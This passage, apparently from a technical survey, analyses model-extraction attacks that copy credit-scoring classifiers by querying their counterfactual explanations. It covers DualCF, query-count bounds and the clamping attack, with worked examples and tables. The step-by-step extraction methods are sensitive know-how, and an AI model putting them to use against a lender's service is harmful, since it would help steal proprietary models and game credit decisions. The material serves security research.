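| Adult, 1,000 uniform queries with counterfactuals | 85.1 | 0.20 |
| Adult, 1,000 queries from marginals with counterfactuals | 93.0 | 0.62 |
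| Adult, 1,000 realistic queries with counterfactuals | 94.2 | 0.69 |
| Default Credit, 4,948 labels | 88.5 | 0 |
| Default Credit, 100 realistic queries with counterfactuals | 97.1 | 0.75 |
| Default Credit, 1,000 realistic queries with counterfactuals | 98.6 | 0.88 |

Fidelity alone doesn't show how much a copy has learned. The label-only copy of the Default Credit model had learned nothing, yet its fidelity was 88.5 per cent, higher than the 85.1 per cent of the Adult copy trained on uniform queries, which had learned a little. The table also shows that the nine points of fidelity lost with uniform queries amount to more than two thirds of the copy's skill.

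For these two datasets, skill is also the lowest possible agreement between the copy and the target on people to whom the target gives the rarer decision. The best Adult copy in the table disagrees with the target on 5.8 per cent of the test set, and the target gives the rarer decision to 18.7 per cent. If all the disagreements were in that group, the copy would agree with the target on 69 per cent of it, which is the copy's skill. Reporting fidelity separately for each decision would show the actual figure.

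A copy can score well on average and still be inaccurate near the decision boundary. Burger fitted simple surrogates around points where a small network was almost undecided, with probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. Their average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood of each point but 0.258 close to it. These surrogates were local explanations rather than stolen models, so the numbers don't carry over to extraction. But an attacker who wants to know which invented applicant will barely get approved needs the copy to be accurate near the boundary.

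### What a working baseline achieves

A fair comparison also requires choosing what to count. Each query with one counterfactual yields two labelled points, so *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes the attack as needing half as many queries for a training set of a given size. The Adult baseline used 8,059 labels, about eight times the attack's 1,000 queries but about four times its 2,000 labelled points. If a service charges separately for decisions and explanations, the attacker pays for both. The operator's computation is a separate measure, because one counterfactual can require thousands of evaluations of the model. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state which of these they are counting.

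Weak baselines have also made attacks that use other kinds of explanation look better than they are. Magara and colleagues built an attack that requests no explanations. It spreads its queries widely and searches between inputs with opposite decisions. On models with continuous features, it beat a published attack guided by LIME explanations by 7 percentage points.

For counterfactuals, *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports nearly the comparison that was missing in 2020. The target was a logistic regression with 68 features, trained on ACSIncome, a newer census dataset on incomes. One attacker saw only decisions on random records, and another saw both decisions and exact L2 counterfactuals for random records. A third saw only decisions but used ActiveThief, an existing method that queries the records about which the current copy is least certain.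 The table gives fidelity in per cent, averaged over 20 runs.

| Queries | Random records, decisions only | Chosen records, decisions only | Random records with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 90.5 |
| 200 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| 1,000 | 97.6 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 5,000 | 99.5 | 99.98 | 99.99 |

A working label-only attack does much better than the 2020 baseline. It reached 97.6 per cent with 1,000 random labels, although the target here was linear and so easier to copy than a neural network. Counterfactuals still helped, and not only because they doubled the number of points, since 200 queries with counterfactuals (400 points) gave a better copy than 1,000 labels.

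Gaikwad estimates a saving in queries of more than 25-fold for a copy with 98 per cent fidelity. That seems too high, because random labels had almost reached that fidelity at 1,000 queries. Interpolating between the budgets in the table suggests a saving of about sixfold over random labels and about twofold over chosen labels. On six other image and text tasks, Gaikwad's estimates of the saving over random labels range from about fivefold to 200-fold.

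The attack achieves these savings even though it discards most of the information it receives. It trains the surrogate on each counterfactual as if it were an ordinary approved or refused applicant, and ignores its position on the decision boundary. With a linear target and exact L2 counterfactuals, a single answer would have been enough to recover that boundary.

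## 2022: Asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual

Wang and colleagues proposed DualCF, an attack that corrects the boundary shift the 2020 attack is prone to. DualCF sends each counterfactual back to the service and asks for its counterfactual.

### Boundary shift on one feature

Suppose a lender looks only at savings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves applicants at 0.70 or above. An attacker submits 0.20, and the lender refuses and returns the counterfactual 0.72. The 2020 attack would train a surrogate on a refusal at 0.20 and an approval at 0.72. Those two examples don't show where between them the decision changes, so the surrogate puts its boundary at the midpoint, 0.46. It then wrongly approves everyone between 0.46 and 0.70, which is 24 per cent of applicants if they are spread evenly over the scale.

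For a logistic surrogate with weight w and constant b, the midpoint follows from the training loss:

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(0.72w+b)}\big)+\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,0.20w+b}\big).$$

For any positive w, the best constant b makes the two exponents equal, so b = −0.46w and the boundary is at 0.46. Further training makes the curve steeper but doesn't move the boundary. Neural networks follow no such exact rule, but Dissanayake and Dutta note that training also tends to keep their boundaries away from the examples on either side.

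More queries reduce the error, because some happen to fall close to the true boundary. If nine refused applicants are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 0.70, the one with the most savings has 0.63 on average. A surrogate that puts its boundary midway between that applicant and 0.72 places it at 0.675, which is 0.025 too low.

An approved applicant would help even more. The 2020 attack also requests counterfactuals for approvals, and an applicant with savings of 0.95 might get the answer 0.68. The surrogate would then have a refusal at 0.68 and an approval at 0.72, and the midpoint would be right. But this repair works only because there is one feature. With more features, the boundary is a line or a surface, and the counterfactuals of approved applicants usually land on a different part of it from those of refused applicants. At a given point on the boundary, the surrogate may therefore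 have a close example on one side and only distant ones on the other.

### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help much

The shift would disappear if the counterfactual were as far beyond the boundary as the query is short of it. Services sometimes require more than bare approval, such as a model probability of 90 per cent for the favourable class. This seems as if it should push the counterfactual well into the approved region.

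Wang and colleagues explain that it often doesn't, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its scores more extreme, so the scores end up close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere and change abruptly at the boundary.

Suppose the savings model reports the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\text{savings}-0.70)}},$$

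where k sets the steepness. A probability of 0.9 requires savings of 0.70 + 2.197/k. If k is 10, that means 0.92. If k is 110, it means 0.72, and even a probability of 0.99 requires only 0.742. The original query was 0.50 below the boundary, so the surrogate's boundary would still be far too low.

Dissanayake and Dutta plotted the target model's scores for counterfactuals from several generators and found that sparse, realistic and robust ones often scored well above 0.5. They concluded that such counterfactuals lie farther inside the approved region. That is likely, but a high score alone doesn't establish it, because a steep model can give a score of 0.9 to a point just past the boundary.

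### The attack step by step

DualCF leaves the first answer where it is and replaces the distant query with a closer example:

1. The attacker submits an input x. The service returns the decision f(x) and a counterfactual c.
2. The attacker submits c. The service returns the opposite decision, f(c), and a counterfactual c′, which gets the same decision as x.
3. The attacker stores c and c′ with their decisions and discards x.
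4. After repeating this for n inputs, the attacker trains a surrogate on the n pairs, keeping both members of a pair in the same batch. (A batch is the small group of examples that a network processes before it adjusts its weights.)

In the savings example, c is 0.72. If the service overshoots by the same amount in the other direction, c′ is 0.68, and the surrogate puts its boundary at 0.70.

Keeping c and c′ in the same batch allows their effects on the surrogate's boundary to cancel. An approved example pulls the boundary down, making more room for approvals, and a refused example pulls it up. When the boundary is halfway between c and c′, the two pulls are equal and the boundary doesn't move. If c and c′ were in different batches, it would move one way and later back again.

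A variant called DualCFX keeps x as a third example. This requires no extra query, since the attacker already has the answer for x, and it gives the surrogate some information about the region away from the boundary. It brings back very little of the boundary shift. With a logistic surrogate of steepness 10, adding the refused applicant at 0.20 to the pair moves the boundary from 0.700 to 0.701, because the surrogate already classifies that applicant with confidence.

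DualCFX loses the exact balance between classes because each triple contains two examples from the class of x. If the target classifies 81 per cent of the queries as refusals, refusals make up 60 per cent of the training set.

### One pair is enough for a linear model

Wang and colleagues proved that a single pair can determine the boundary of a linear target. Let the target approve when w·x + b ≥ 0, and let u be the direction of w, scaled to length 1. Under L2, the shortest path from a refused x to the boundary runs along u and meets the boundary at some point p. A service that overshoots by δ returns

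$$c=p+\delta u.$$

The shortest path from c back to the boundary runs along the same line in the opposite direction and meets the boundary at p again. If the service overshoots by δ on this side too, it returns

$$c'=p-\delta u.$$

The midpoint of c and c′ is therefore p, which lies on the boundary. Their difference is 2δu, which points in the direction of the weights. This point and direction determine the linear boundary. The same argument works for an approved x, with the signs reversed.

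A surrogate trained on the pair learns this boundary. As in the savings example, the best constant puts the surrogate's boundary through the midpoint. For weights of a given size, the loss is lowest when they point along c − c′, since that direction separates the two examples most strongly. An ordinary penalty on large weights doesn't change the direction.

For the two-feature lender and the applicant at (0.6, 0.5), p is (0.744, 0.692) and u is (0.6, 0.8), so an overshoot of 0.05 adds (0.03, 0.04):

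| Point | Income | Savings | 3·income + 4·savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, x | 0.600 | 0.500 | 3.80 |
| Counterfactual, c | 0.774 | 0.732 | 5.25 |
| Counterfactual of c, c′ | 0.714 | 0.652 | 4.75 |
| Midpoint of c and c′ | 0.744 | 0.692 | 5.00 |

The difference between c and c′ is (0.06, 0.08), which is 0.02 times (3, 4). The attacker can take 3 and 4 as the weights and substitute the midpoint to get the threshold, 5.

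The first answer already gave the direction, because c − x is (0.174, 0.232), also a multiple of (3, 4), but it did not give the threshold. A surrogate trained on x and c would set the threshold at 4.525, midway between 3.80 and 5.25, and would approve 25.5 per cent of the square of possible applicants instead of 16.7 per cent. For a linear model under L2, then, the second call only corrects the threshold.

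### Unequal, tiny and L1 overshoots

The proof assumes that the service overshoots equally on both sides. A linear model with logistic scores satisfies this if the service requires the same confidence in each direction, say 0.9 for an approval and 0.1 for a refusal. The assumption fails if the service applies a strict threshold when advising refused applicants but returns the boundary point to approved ones. With overshoots of 0.05 and zero, the toy lender's midpoint moves to (0.759, 0.712) and the copied threshold to 5.125. The direction is still right, but the copy wrongly refuses about 2 per cent of the square. A network's score can also be steeper on one side of the boundary than on the other, and equal confidence then produces unequal distances.

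DualCF is also less reliable when the counterfactuals are too close to the decision boundary. If the toy lender returned exact boundary points in both directions, c and c′ would be the same point with opposite labels, and the pair would give no direction. Rounding can cause errors even when the two points are slightly apart. With an overshoot of 0.001 and answers rounded to three decimals, c becomes (0.745, 0.693) and c′ becomes (0.743, 0.691). Their difference is (0.002, 0.002), so an attacker would infer that the two weights are equal. An attacker who noticed this could take the direction from x and c, which are far enough apart that rounding doesn't matter, and use the pair only for the position.

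Under L1, a single pair isn't enough either. The toy lender would tell the applicant to change only savings. With an overshoot of 0.05, this gives c = (0.6, 0.85) and c′ = (0.6, 0.75). Their midpoint is on the boundary, but the two points differ only in savings, so a surrogate trained on them would ignore income. A second applicant, at (0.9, 0.3), would produce a pair with savings of 0.625 and 0.525. The line that separates the two pairs by the widest margin is the lender's true boundary. With 23 features, an attacker would again need about 23 pairs.

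### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two synthetic and three real datasets. They repeated it 100 times for each number of queries and plotted the average fidelity, which they call agreement, and its spread. The spread matters because a real attacker gets only one run. DualCF produced a high-fidelity copy with fewer queries than the methods they compared it with, but its advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. This fits the savings example, since a larger pool of ordinary queries already contains more examples near the boundary.

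They plotted their results as curves rather than tabulating them. Dissanayake and Dutta later compared DualCFX with the 2020 attack and published numbers for the credit-card data and for HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications from the scoring company FICO. In this comparison, the service explained both approvals and refusals. The table gives fidelity in per cent.

| Data, surrogate architecture and starting queries | 2020 attack, test data | DualCFX, test data | 2020 attack, random inputs | DualCFX, random inputs |
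|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, known, 100 | 95 | 99 | 90 | 95 |
| Credit card, known, 200 | 96 | 99 | 90 | 96 |
| Credit card, unknown, 100 | 92 | 98 | 88 | 92 |
| Credit card, unknown, 200 | 96 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| HELOC, known, 100 | 94 | 97 | 91 | 98 |
| HELOC, known, 200 | 96 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| HELOC, unknown, 100 | 92 | 91 | 88 | 92 |
| HELOC, unknown, 200 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 94 |

On test data, DualCFX leads by an average of 3 points with 100 starting queries and about 1 point with 200. On random inputs, its lead falls only from 5 points to about 4, perhaps because boundary shift causes more errors in regions where real applicants are rare.

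These rows favor DualCFX, however, because it requests two counterfactuals for each starting query. A fairer comparison gives both attacks 200 calls, so DualCFX starts from 100 queries and the 2020 attack from 200. DualCFX's average lead is then half a point on test data and 3 points on random inputs. An attacker who cares only about typical applicants could do nearly as well by submitting new applicants instead of requesting second counterfactuals.

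DualCFX did worse than the 2020 attack on HELOC test data when the target's architecture was unknown. DualCFX trains on everything the 2020 attack has, plus c′, so missing information can't be the reason. Perhaps the surrogate, which had one more hidden layer than the target, had trouble fitting examples that lie very close together and have opposite labels. The same surrogate did well on the credit-card data, so a mismatched architecture doesn't always cause this problem.

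Khouna and colleagues found even less advantage when they tried DualCF on decision trees and random forests and counted every call to the service. With 3,000 queries against forests trained on COMPAS, DualCF had 98 to 99 per cent fidelity on test data when DiCE supplied the counterfactuals, and the 2020 attack had 100 per cent. Their version of COMPAS has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so 3,000 queries could cover much of the input space, making it hard for any method to outperform the others.

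They also found that, for both attacks, DiCE's rough answers often produced better copies than exact ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that the best training examples are pairs of points close together on either side of the boundary. Khouna and colleagues suggest that DiCE's answers help because they are more varied. The geometry of trees may also contribute. A tree's boundary consists of many flat pieces, and an exact pair locates one threshold very precisely but doesn't show where that piece ends.

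### Changing one condition at a time

Wang and colleagues also varied five conditions of the attack, each of which the linear case gives a reason to test: the probability threshold for counterfactuals, the distance, the surrogate's capacity, the balance between classes, and whether the training examples were shuffled.

A higher threshold moves c and c′ farther apart but leaves their midpoint alone, provided that the overshoots stay equal. The choice of distance matters more when there are few pairs, since L1 pairs reveal the direction of the boundary only in combination. (The paper prints the formulas for L1 and L2 under each other's names, so its labels for this comparison need some care.)

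Capacity is how complicated a boundary the surrogate can draw. A surrogate with too little capacity can't follow a curved boundary however good the pairs are, and one with too much can separate every c from its c′ but still get the boundary wrong between pairs. DualCF should suffer less from class imbalance than label-only attacks do, because its pairs are balanced, like those of the 2020 attack. Shuffling separates the members of a pair but keeps both in the training set. Their effects on the boundary still roughly cancel over a full pass through the data, so if shuffling does any harm, it should make training less steady rather than consistently shift the boundary.

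### Two calls, and a service that explains approvals

Each pair takes two calls, so 1,000 calls yield pairs from 500 places along the boundary, while the 2020 attack would get counterfactuals from 1,000 places. Pairs are the better use of calls when the surrogate's main problem is a misplaced boundary, but not when it is still missing parts of the boundary. The attacker also needs two rounds of queries, because the second round submits the counterfactuals returned in the first. An operator could look for inputs that match counterfactuals it has recently issued, although an honest applicant who followed the advice exactly would submit the same input.

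The harder requirement is that the service must explain approvals. When x is a refused applicant, c is an approved one, and the attacker must ask what would get that person refused. The 2020 attack also used two-sided counterfactuals, although Oksuz and colleagues describe DualCF as an improvement on one-sided extraction. DualCF's contribution is to get examples from both sides of the decision boundary at the same place.

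*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) proposes that lenders explain approvals for the applicant's own benefit. The explanation gives a safety margin, which is how much a successful applicant's finances could worsen before the model would refuse them. In the paper's example, an approved applicant learns that the lender would have refused if three measures of existing debt had been 55, 93 and 68. These explanations were aimed at a probability of exactly 0.5. A lender that used this target for approvals and a more cautious one for refusals would produce the unequal overshoots that displace DualCF's midpoint.

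Dissanayake and Dutta designed an attack for services that explain only refusals, and it also matched or beat DualCFX when both had two-sided answers. Against a linear model, an attacker can get around this restriction without a new training method. The boundary crosses the straight line from x to c, and label queries can find the crossing by bisection, as Magara and colleagues do between inputs with opposite decisions. For the toy applicant, that line is 0.29 long, so nine label queries locate the boundary to within 0.001. These queries replace the second counterfactual, and they work whether or not the service overshoots equally on both sides.

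## 2024: How many counterfactuals a faithful copy requires

Wang and colleagues' proof covers only linear models. For curved boundaries, the 2020 and 2022 attacks were tested experimentally, but without an estimate of how many queries a good copy needs. Dissanayake and Dutta derived such estimates in 2024, assuming that the service returns the exact closest counterfactuals under L2 distance. They found that the number of queries depends heavily on how many features the model has.

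### The right angle at the boundary

For a lender with a linear model, the shortest path from a refused applicant to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. The same holds for a curved boundary if it is smooth at the point where the path arrives. A ball centered on the refused applicant x, growing until it touches the approved region, first touches it at the closest counterfactual, c. Everything inside the ball is still refused, so the ball touches the boundary at c without crossing it, and the two share a tangent plane there. The line from x to c is a radius of the ball, so it meets that plane at a right angle.

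The attacker knows x and c, and can therefore write down the tangent plane without another query. It consists of all points z for which

$$(c-x)\cdot(z-c)=0.$$

The argument works for any smooth boundary, but it can fail at the edge of the input space. Dissanayake and Dutta scale every feature to run from 0 to 1. The toy lender does the same, and approves applicants when 3·income + 4·savings reaches 5. An applicant at (1, 0.1) is 1.6 points short, and the perpendicular path to the boundary leads to an income of 1.19, which is off the scale. The closest approved applicant on the scale is (1, 0.5), so an attacker who assumed the path was perpendicular would conclude that only savings matter. About 17 per cent of the square of possible applicants would get a misleading answer like this. The attacker can still recognise these answers, because one feature is at its limit. Otto and colleagues avoid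 the problem by assuming that features have no limits.

### Enclosing the approved region

Suppose the approved region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two approved applicants passes only through approved applicants. The whole region then lies on one side of every tangent plane, so each counterfactual lets the attacker rule out everything on the other side. After n answers, the remaining region is a polytope, a region with flat faces, and the copy approves everyone in it.

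If a lender approves everyone within a distance of 1 from an ideal applicant at (1, 1), its boundary is a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and it approves 78.5 per cent of the square. An applicant at (0.28, 0.04) is refused and gets the counterfactual (0.4, 0.2). The change is (0.12, 0.16), so the tangent line is 3·income + 4·savings = 2, and the attacker can infer that the lender refuses everyone below it. A copy built on this one answer makes the wrong decision for 4.8 per cent of the square. Another refused applicant, at (0.04, 0.28), gets (0.2, 0.4), which adds the line 4·income + 3·savings = 2 and reduces the error to 2.4 per cent. The copy's only mistakes are approving some people whom the lender refuses.

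Dissanayake and Dutta's theorem gives the rate at which this error falls. It requires a convex approved region whose boundary has a continuous second derivative, which rules out corners and sudden changes in curvature. The attacker draws n queries independently at random, and the test inputs are uniform over the unit cube. Then, as n goes to infinity,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Fid}]=1-\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=O\!\left(n^{-2/(d-1)}\right),$$

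where d is the number of features. The O means that for large n the error is at most some fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. The theorem doesn't give the multiple, which depends on the shape of the boundary.

### Where the exponent comes from

The rate comes from a result in geometry. In *Approximation of smooth convex bodies by random circumscribed polytopes*, Böröczky and Reitzner (2004) chose n random points on the surface of a convex body, formed a polytope around the body from the tangent planes at those points, and calculated the polytope's expected volume. With uniform test inputs, a copy's error is the share of the cube that the polytope wrongly includes, so the expected volume determines the copy's expected fidelity.

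Hoehner (2025), in *From Circles to Convex Bodies*, a survey of such approximations, explains why the exponent is 2/(d − 1). The boundary of a d-dimensional region has d − 1 dimensions. If n tangent points divide it into n patches of similar size, the width of a patch is proportional to

$$\rho=n^{-1/(d-1)}.$$

A smooth surface curves away from its tangent plane in proportion to the square of the distance from the point of contact, so the gap between them is of order ρ² over a patch of width ρ. Multiplying this gap by the boundary's fixed area gives a total error of order ρ², or n^(−2/(d−1)).

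Replacing random boundary points with random queries works only if the queries produce tangent points on every part of the boundary. With the circular lender, the refused region narrows to nothing at both ends of the arc, so few random refusals land there and the ends stay poorly mapped. Counterfactuals for approved applicants would fix this, because the boundary points closest to uniformly drawn approvals are spread evenly along the arc.

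Choosing queries cleverly gains an attacker little if the copy has to be a polytope. According to Hoehner, random tangent planes do nearly as well as the best possible ones, and for a ball no choice of planes improves the exponent. The attacker can still gain a constant factor by placing more tangent points where the boundary curves most. Moving the faces slightly inward also helps, because the copy's errors then fall on both sides of the boundary. For the best polytopes with a given number of faces, the constants that Hoehner collects imply that the total error is then a quarter smaller than with tangent faces for two features, and about half as large for three.

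### What more features cost

Solving the rate for n shows that halving the error multiplies the number of queries by 2^((d−1)/2).

| Features | Factor in queries to halve the error | Factor in queries to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 11 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 23 | 2,048 | 100 billion |

The last two rows match the Adult and Default Credit data. If a copy of a 23-feature model disagreed with its target on 10 per cent of inputs after 100 queries, at this rate it would need about 205,000 queries to reach 5 per cent and ten trillion to reach 1 per cent.

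These numbers follow from how many patches it takes to cover the boundary. With 23 features the boundary has 22 dimensions, so halving the width of every patch takes 2²² times as many patches and cuts the error to a quarter. Halving the error takes the square root of that factor, which is 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as many patches.

Other ways of learning a curved region in many dimensions are similarly hard. In *Learning convex bodies is hard*, Goyal and Rademacher (2009) proved that a learner who receives random points from inside an unknown convex region needs, for some regions, a number of points that grows exponentially with √(d/ε) to learn the region within a relative error ε. The growth is still exponential if the learner can also ask whether any chosen point belongs to the region, which amounts to a label query. Their proof doesn't cover a learner who receives closest boundary points, so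 it leaves open how much counterfactuals could help in the worst case.

### Boundaries that curve the other way

Now suppose the refused region is convex: a disc of radius 1 with refusals inside and approvals all around it. Each counterfactual still gives a tangent line, and the lines now enclose the refusals, but the queries must be closer together to produce the same spacing between tangent points. Two refused applicants who are 0.5 from the centre and 0.05 apart get counterfactuals 0.1 apart. If the refusals were instead outside the disc, two applicants 1.5 from the centre could be 0.15 apart and get the same spacing. Moving to the closest point of a convex region from outside brings points together, while moving to its edge from inside can spread them out. Dissanayake and Dutta conclude that a concave boundary needs a much denser set of queries for equally spaced tangent planes.

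In the disc, evenly spread refusals have evenly spread counterfactuals, so n queries still give n well-placed tangent lines. The attacker can do worse with uneven shapes, depending on which region has the corner. If a convex approved region has a sharply rounded corner, a wedge of refused applicants outside it have their closest counterfactuals there, so random queries find the corner quickly. If the refused region has the sharp corner, few applicants inside it have their closest counterfactual near the tip, because one of the two sides is almost always nearer. The attacker then gets the fewest tangent planes where flat pieces fit the boundary worst.

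Many boundaries are convex in some places and concave in others. The attacker can't copy such a boundary just by intersecting half-spaces, because a plane that touches the approved region at one bulge may cut through another. Each tangent plane is reliable only near its point of contact. Dissanayake and Dutta's theorem about neural networks addresses this case.

### A grid for ReLU networks

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass a positive input unchanged and return zero for a negative one. A network of such units has a decision boundary made of flat pieces that meet at creases. An attacker who obtains one exact counterfactual on each piece knows the plane containing that piece.

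Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into a grid of equal cells, small enough to treat the boundary inside each one as flat. (Some cells will contain a crease, but their share of the volume shrinks as the grid gets finer.) Let k be the number of cells that the boundary passes through. Each of these cells has a catchment, the set of inputs whose closest counterfactual lies in that cell, and v is the smallest catchment's share of the input space's volume. Reconstruction succeeds if the attacker gets at least one counterfactual in every boundary cell.

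A uniformly random query misses a given catchment with probability at most 1 − v, and n independent queries all miss it with probability at most (1 − v)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of the k cells stays empty can't exceed the sum of k such terms, so

$$P(\text{reconstruction})\ge 1-k(1-v)^n.$$

Suppose the boundary crosses seven cells and the smallest catchment holds 5 per cent of the inputs. Up to 37 queries, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound is useless. It turns positive at 38 and reaches about 96 per cent at 100. If all seven catchments held exactly 5 per cent, the true probability of success at 38 queries would already be about 32 per cent. The bound is much lower because adding the seven probabilities counts a run once for every cell it misses.

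In practice v matters more than k, because the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/v but only with the logarithm of k. A thin wedge of refusals between two approved regions can make v tiny. If the wedge holds 0.1 per cent of the input space, and only applicants inside it have their closest counterfactuals on its walls, an attacker needs about 3,000 random queries for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

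The grid also makes the bound worsen quickly as the number of features grows. With 23 features and only two cells along each, a flat boundary at right angles to one feature's axis crosses 2²², or about 4.2 million, cells. Catchments don't overlap, so v is at most 1/k, and the bound requires at least 77 million queries to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of success. Yet one counterfactual would reveal the whole boundary. The proof counts cells because they are easy to count, but an attacker who noticed that neighbouring cells share a plane would need far fewer queries.

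### Linear models with one-sided answers

A linear boundary is a single flat piece, so no grid is necessary. If the service explains only refusals, the attacker succeeds once at least one query has met with a refusal. Dissanayake and Dutta give the probability as

$$P(\text{reconstruction})=1-(1-v)^n,$$

where v is now the share of the input space that the model refuses. The toy lender refuses five sixths of the square, which gives 83 per cent after one random query and 97 per cent after two. Against a lender who refused only 20 per cent of inputs, a 95 per cent chance would take 14 queries. If the service also explains approvals, every query produces a counterfactual and a single one is certain to be enough.

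One-sided answers therefore give a linear model very little protection. The formula assumes an attacker who queries at random, but anyone who can invent an obviously bad application will be refused on the first attempt and can then recover the boundary. Both results need a small correction for answers at the edge of the input space. For the toy lender, the share of the square that yields a refusal where the line from the application to its counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle is 67 per cent instead of 83. Even with two-sided answers, one random query fails about 17 per cent of the time.

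### Why a few hundred queries often work

The numbers for 23 features seem hard to reconcile with the experiments. Aïvodji and colleagues' copy of a 23-feature credit model agreed with its target on 97.1 per cent of test inputs after 100 queries. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) reported high fidelity from small samples, even with limited, noisy access to the target's answers.

Part of the explanation is that the theorem describes how many more queries it takes to improve an existing copy, and the first version may be good enough. One tangent plane removes all the error if the target is linear, and most of it if the boundary is only slightly curved. Halving the small remainder might well take thousands of times as many queries, but few attackers would bother. In Hoehner's formulas, curvature affects the constant in front of n^(−2/(d−1)), so a nearly flat boundary has the same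 exponent as a ball but a far smaller error. The ball is the usual benchmark for the hardest case because it curves equally everywhere and has no flat areas that could be approximated with fewer faces.

Dissanayake and Dutta also ran an experiment whose results are consistent with this. They trained target networks with different penalties on large weights and estimated how abruptly each network's score could change. Networks whose scores could change more abruptly were harder to copy. The steepness of the score and the curvature of the boundary are different properties, but stronger penalties tend to reduce both.

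The bounds also depend on how success is defined. Under the grid bound, a copy fails if it misses a single boundary cell, even if that cell affects almost no applicants. The polytope theorem uses average agreement over the whole cube, which is not much easier to achieve, because the worst gap between a smooth convex body and its best polytope shrinks at the same rate as the average gap. High average agreement over real applicants is easier to reach, because their features are correlated and they occupy a small part of the cube.

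In tests on Adult, Dissanayake and Dutta copied three target architectures with three surrogate architectures each, using the 2020 method as a baseline. Averaged over the nine combinations, doubling the queries from 100 to 200 reduced the baseline's error on test data from 13.3 to 7.9 per cent, but only from 23 to 21 per cent on uniform inputs. Boundary shift may cause some of the remaining error. Their proposed remedy, a training loss that treats counterfactuals separately, did better on uniform inputs. On HELOC, however, the baseline's error fell by about a quarter on both kinds of input, so realistic test data don't always make copying easier.

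An attacker doesn't have to build a polytope. For the circular lender, the lines from the applicants at (0.28, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.28) through their counterfactuals meet at (1, 1), the centre of the circle. An attacker who guesses that the boundary is circular can copy it exactly from these two answers. The same method works for a sphere in 23 dimensions, the shape for which polytopes do worst. An attacker who trains a neural-network surrogate makes no such explicit guess, but training tends to favour simple boundaries. If the target's boundary is also simple, the surrogate can correctly fill in large stretches between the counterfactuals.

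### Testing the rate

Dissanayake and Dutta checked the polytope theorem on spherical boundaries. The approved region was the set of points in the unit cube within a distance of 1 from the corner (1, 1, …, 1), which in two dimensions is the approved region of the circular lender above. They built polytopes from closest counterfactuals and plotted the error against the number of queries for several dimensions. The measured errors agreed with the theoretical upper bound.

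A sphere is a demanding shape for this test, but uniform inputs make the size of the error hard to interpret when there are many features. The approved region fills 52 per cent of the cube when there are three features but only 0.25 per cent when there are ten. A ten-feature copy that refused everybody would therefore have a fidelity of 99.75 per cent, which makes the slope of the curve more informative than its height.

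They also compared the theorem's rate with the results of two attacks on neural networks, trained on Adult and HELOC. In both, the error fell faster than n^(−2/(d−1)). They had shifted the curves vertically to make them easier to compare, so again only the slopes are meaningful. This is not strictly a test of the theorem, because the surrogates were networks instead of polytopes and nobody had established that the approved regions were convex. But the results suggest that the theorem underestimates how quickly the error falls for models of this kind.

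### Approximate answers and missing bounds

All these results depend on exact counterfactuals, which a service may be unable to compute. The review *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) found that computing an optimal counterfactual is hard for most kinds of model. The exceptions include decision trees and monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature can only move the decision in one direction. Most of the proofs are for yes-or-no features, so the results may not hold for numerical features such as income and savings.

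A small error in a counterfactual can tilt the tangent plane a lot. Suppose the circular lender answers the applicant at (0.28, 0.04) with (0.43, 0.18) instead of (0.4, 0.2). The new answer is a valid counterfactual and only 2.6 per cent farther from the applicant than the closest one. But the line from the applicant to the answer is off by about 10 degrees, which tilts the attacker's plane by the same angle. The copy would refuse an applicant at (0.2, 0.41), whom the lender approves. Further queries can't correct this mistake, because each new plane removes more of the copy's approved region. An attacker who expects approximate answers is better off training a surrogate, because training can balance conflicting examples.

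The theorems also give no rate for smooth boundaries that are neither convex nor concave, or for L1 counterfactuals. Even where they apply, they don't give the constant needed to turn a rate into a number of queries. Otto and colleagues note that for many classes of model, nobody has yet worked out how many queries a complete extraction takes. Decision trees have been an exception since 2025.

The larger difficulty for a lender who wants to limit queries is that the bounds only give a number of counterfactuals with which an attacker will probably succeed. A safe limit would require a number below which every method fails. For a model with 23 features, one method can need two thousand times as many queries to halve its copy's error, while another copies the model from a single answer.

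## 2024: Copying a model that explains only its rejections

DualCF doesn't work against a lender who explains only refusals. One reason for this policy is that approved applicants don't ask for explanations. Another, given by Zhao and colleagues, is that the platform reveals less about its model. Dissanayake and Dutta designed the Counterfactual Clamping Attack for this situation in the same 2024 paper as their query bounds.

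### Close examples on one side only

Boundary shift is worse when the model explains only its rejections, because the attacker has hardly any refused examples as close to the boundary as the counterfactuals. If the attacker trains the surrogate on the counterfactuals as ordinary approvals, as in the 2020 attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, the surrogate's boundary moves into the refused region, with few nearby refused examples to counteract the shift.

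The effect appears on the HELOC home-equity data, where surrogates trained with the 2020 method gave scores above 0.5 to noticeably more of the applicants the target rejects than clamped surrogates did.

### Agreement at the counterfactuals

The new attack starts from a simple argument about how fast scores can change. A score is Lipschitz continuous with constant γ if moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most γr. Let m be the target's score and m̃ the surrogate's, with constants γ and γ̃, and suppose the two agree at a counterfactual w. For a boundary point x within a distance δ of w,

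$$|\tilde m(x)-m(x)|\le|\tilde m(x)-\tilde m(w)|+|m(w)-m(x)|\le(\tilde\gamma+\gamma)\,\delta.$$

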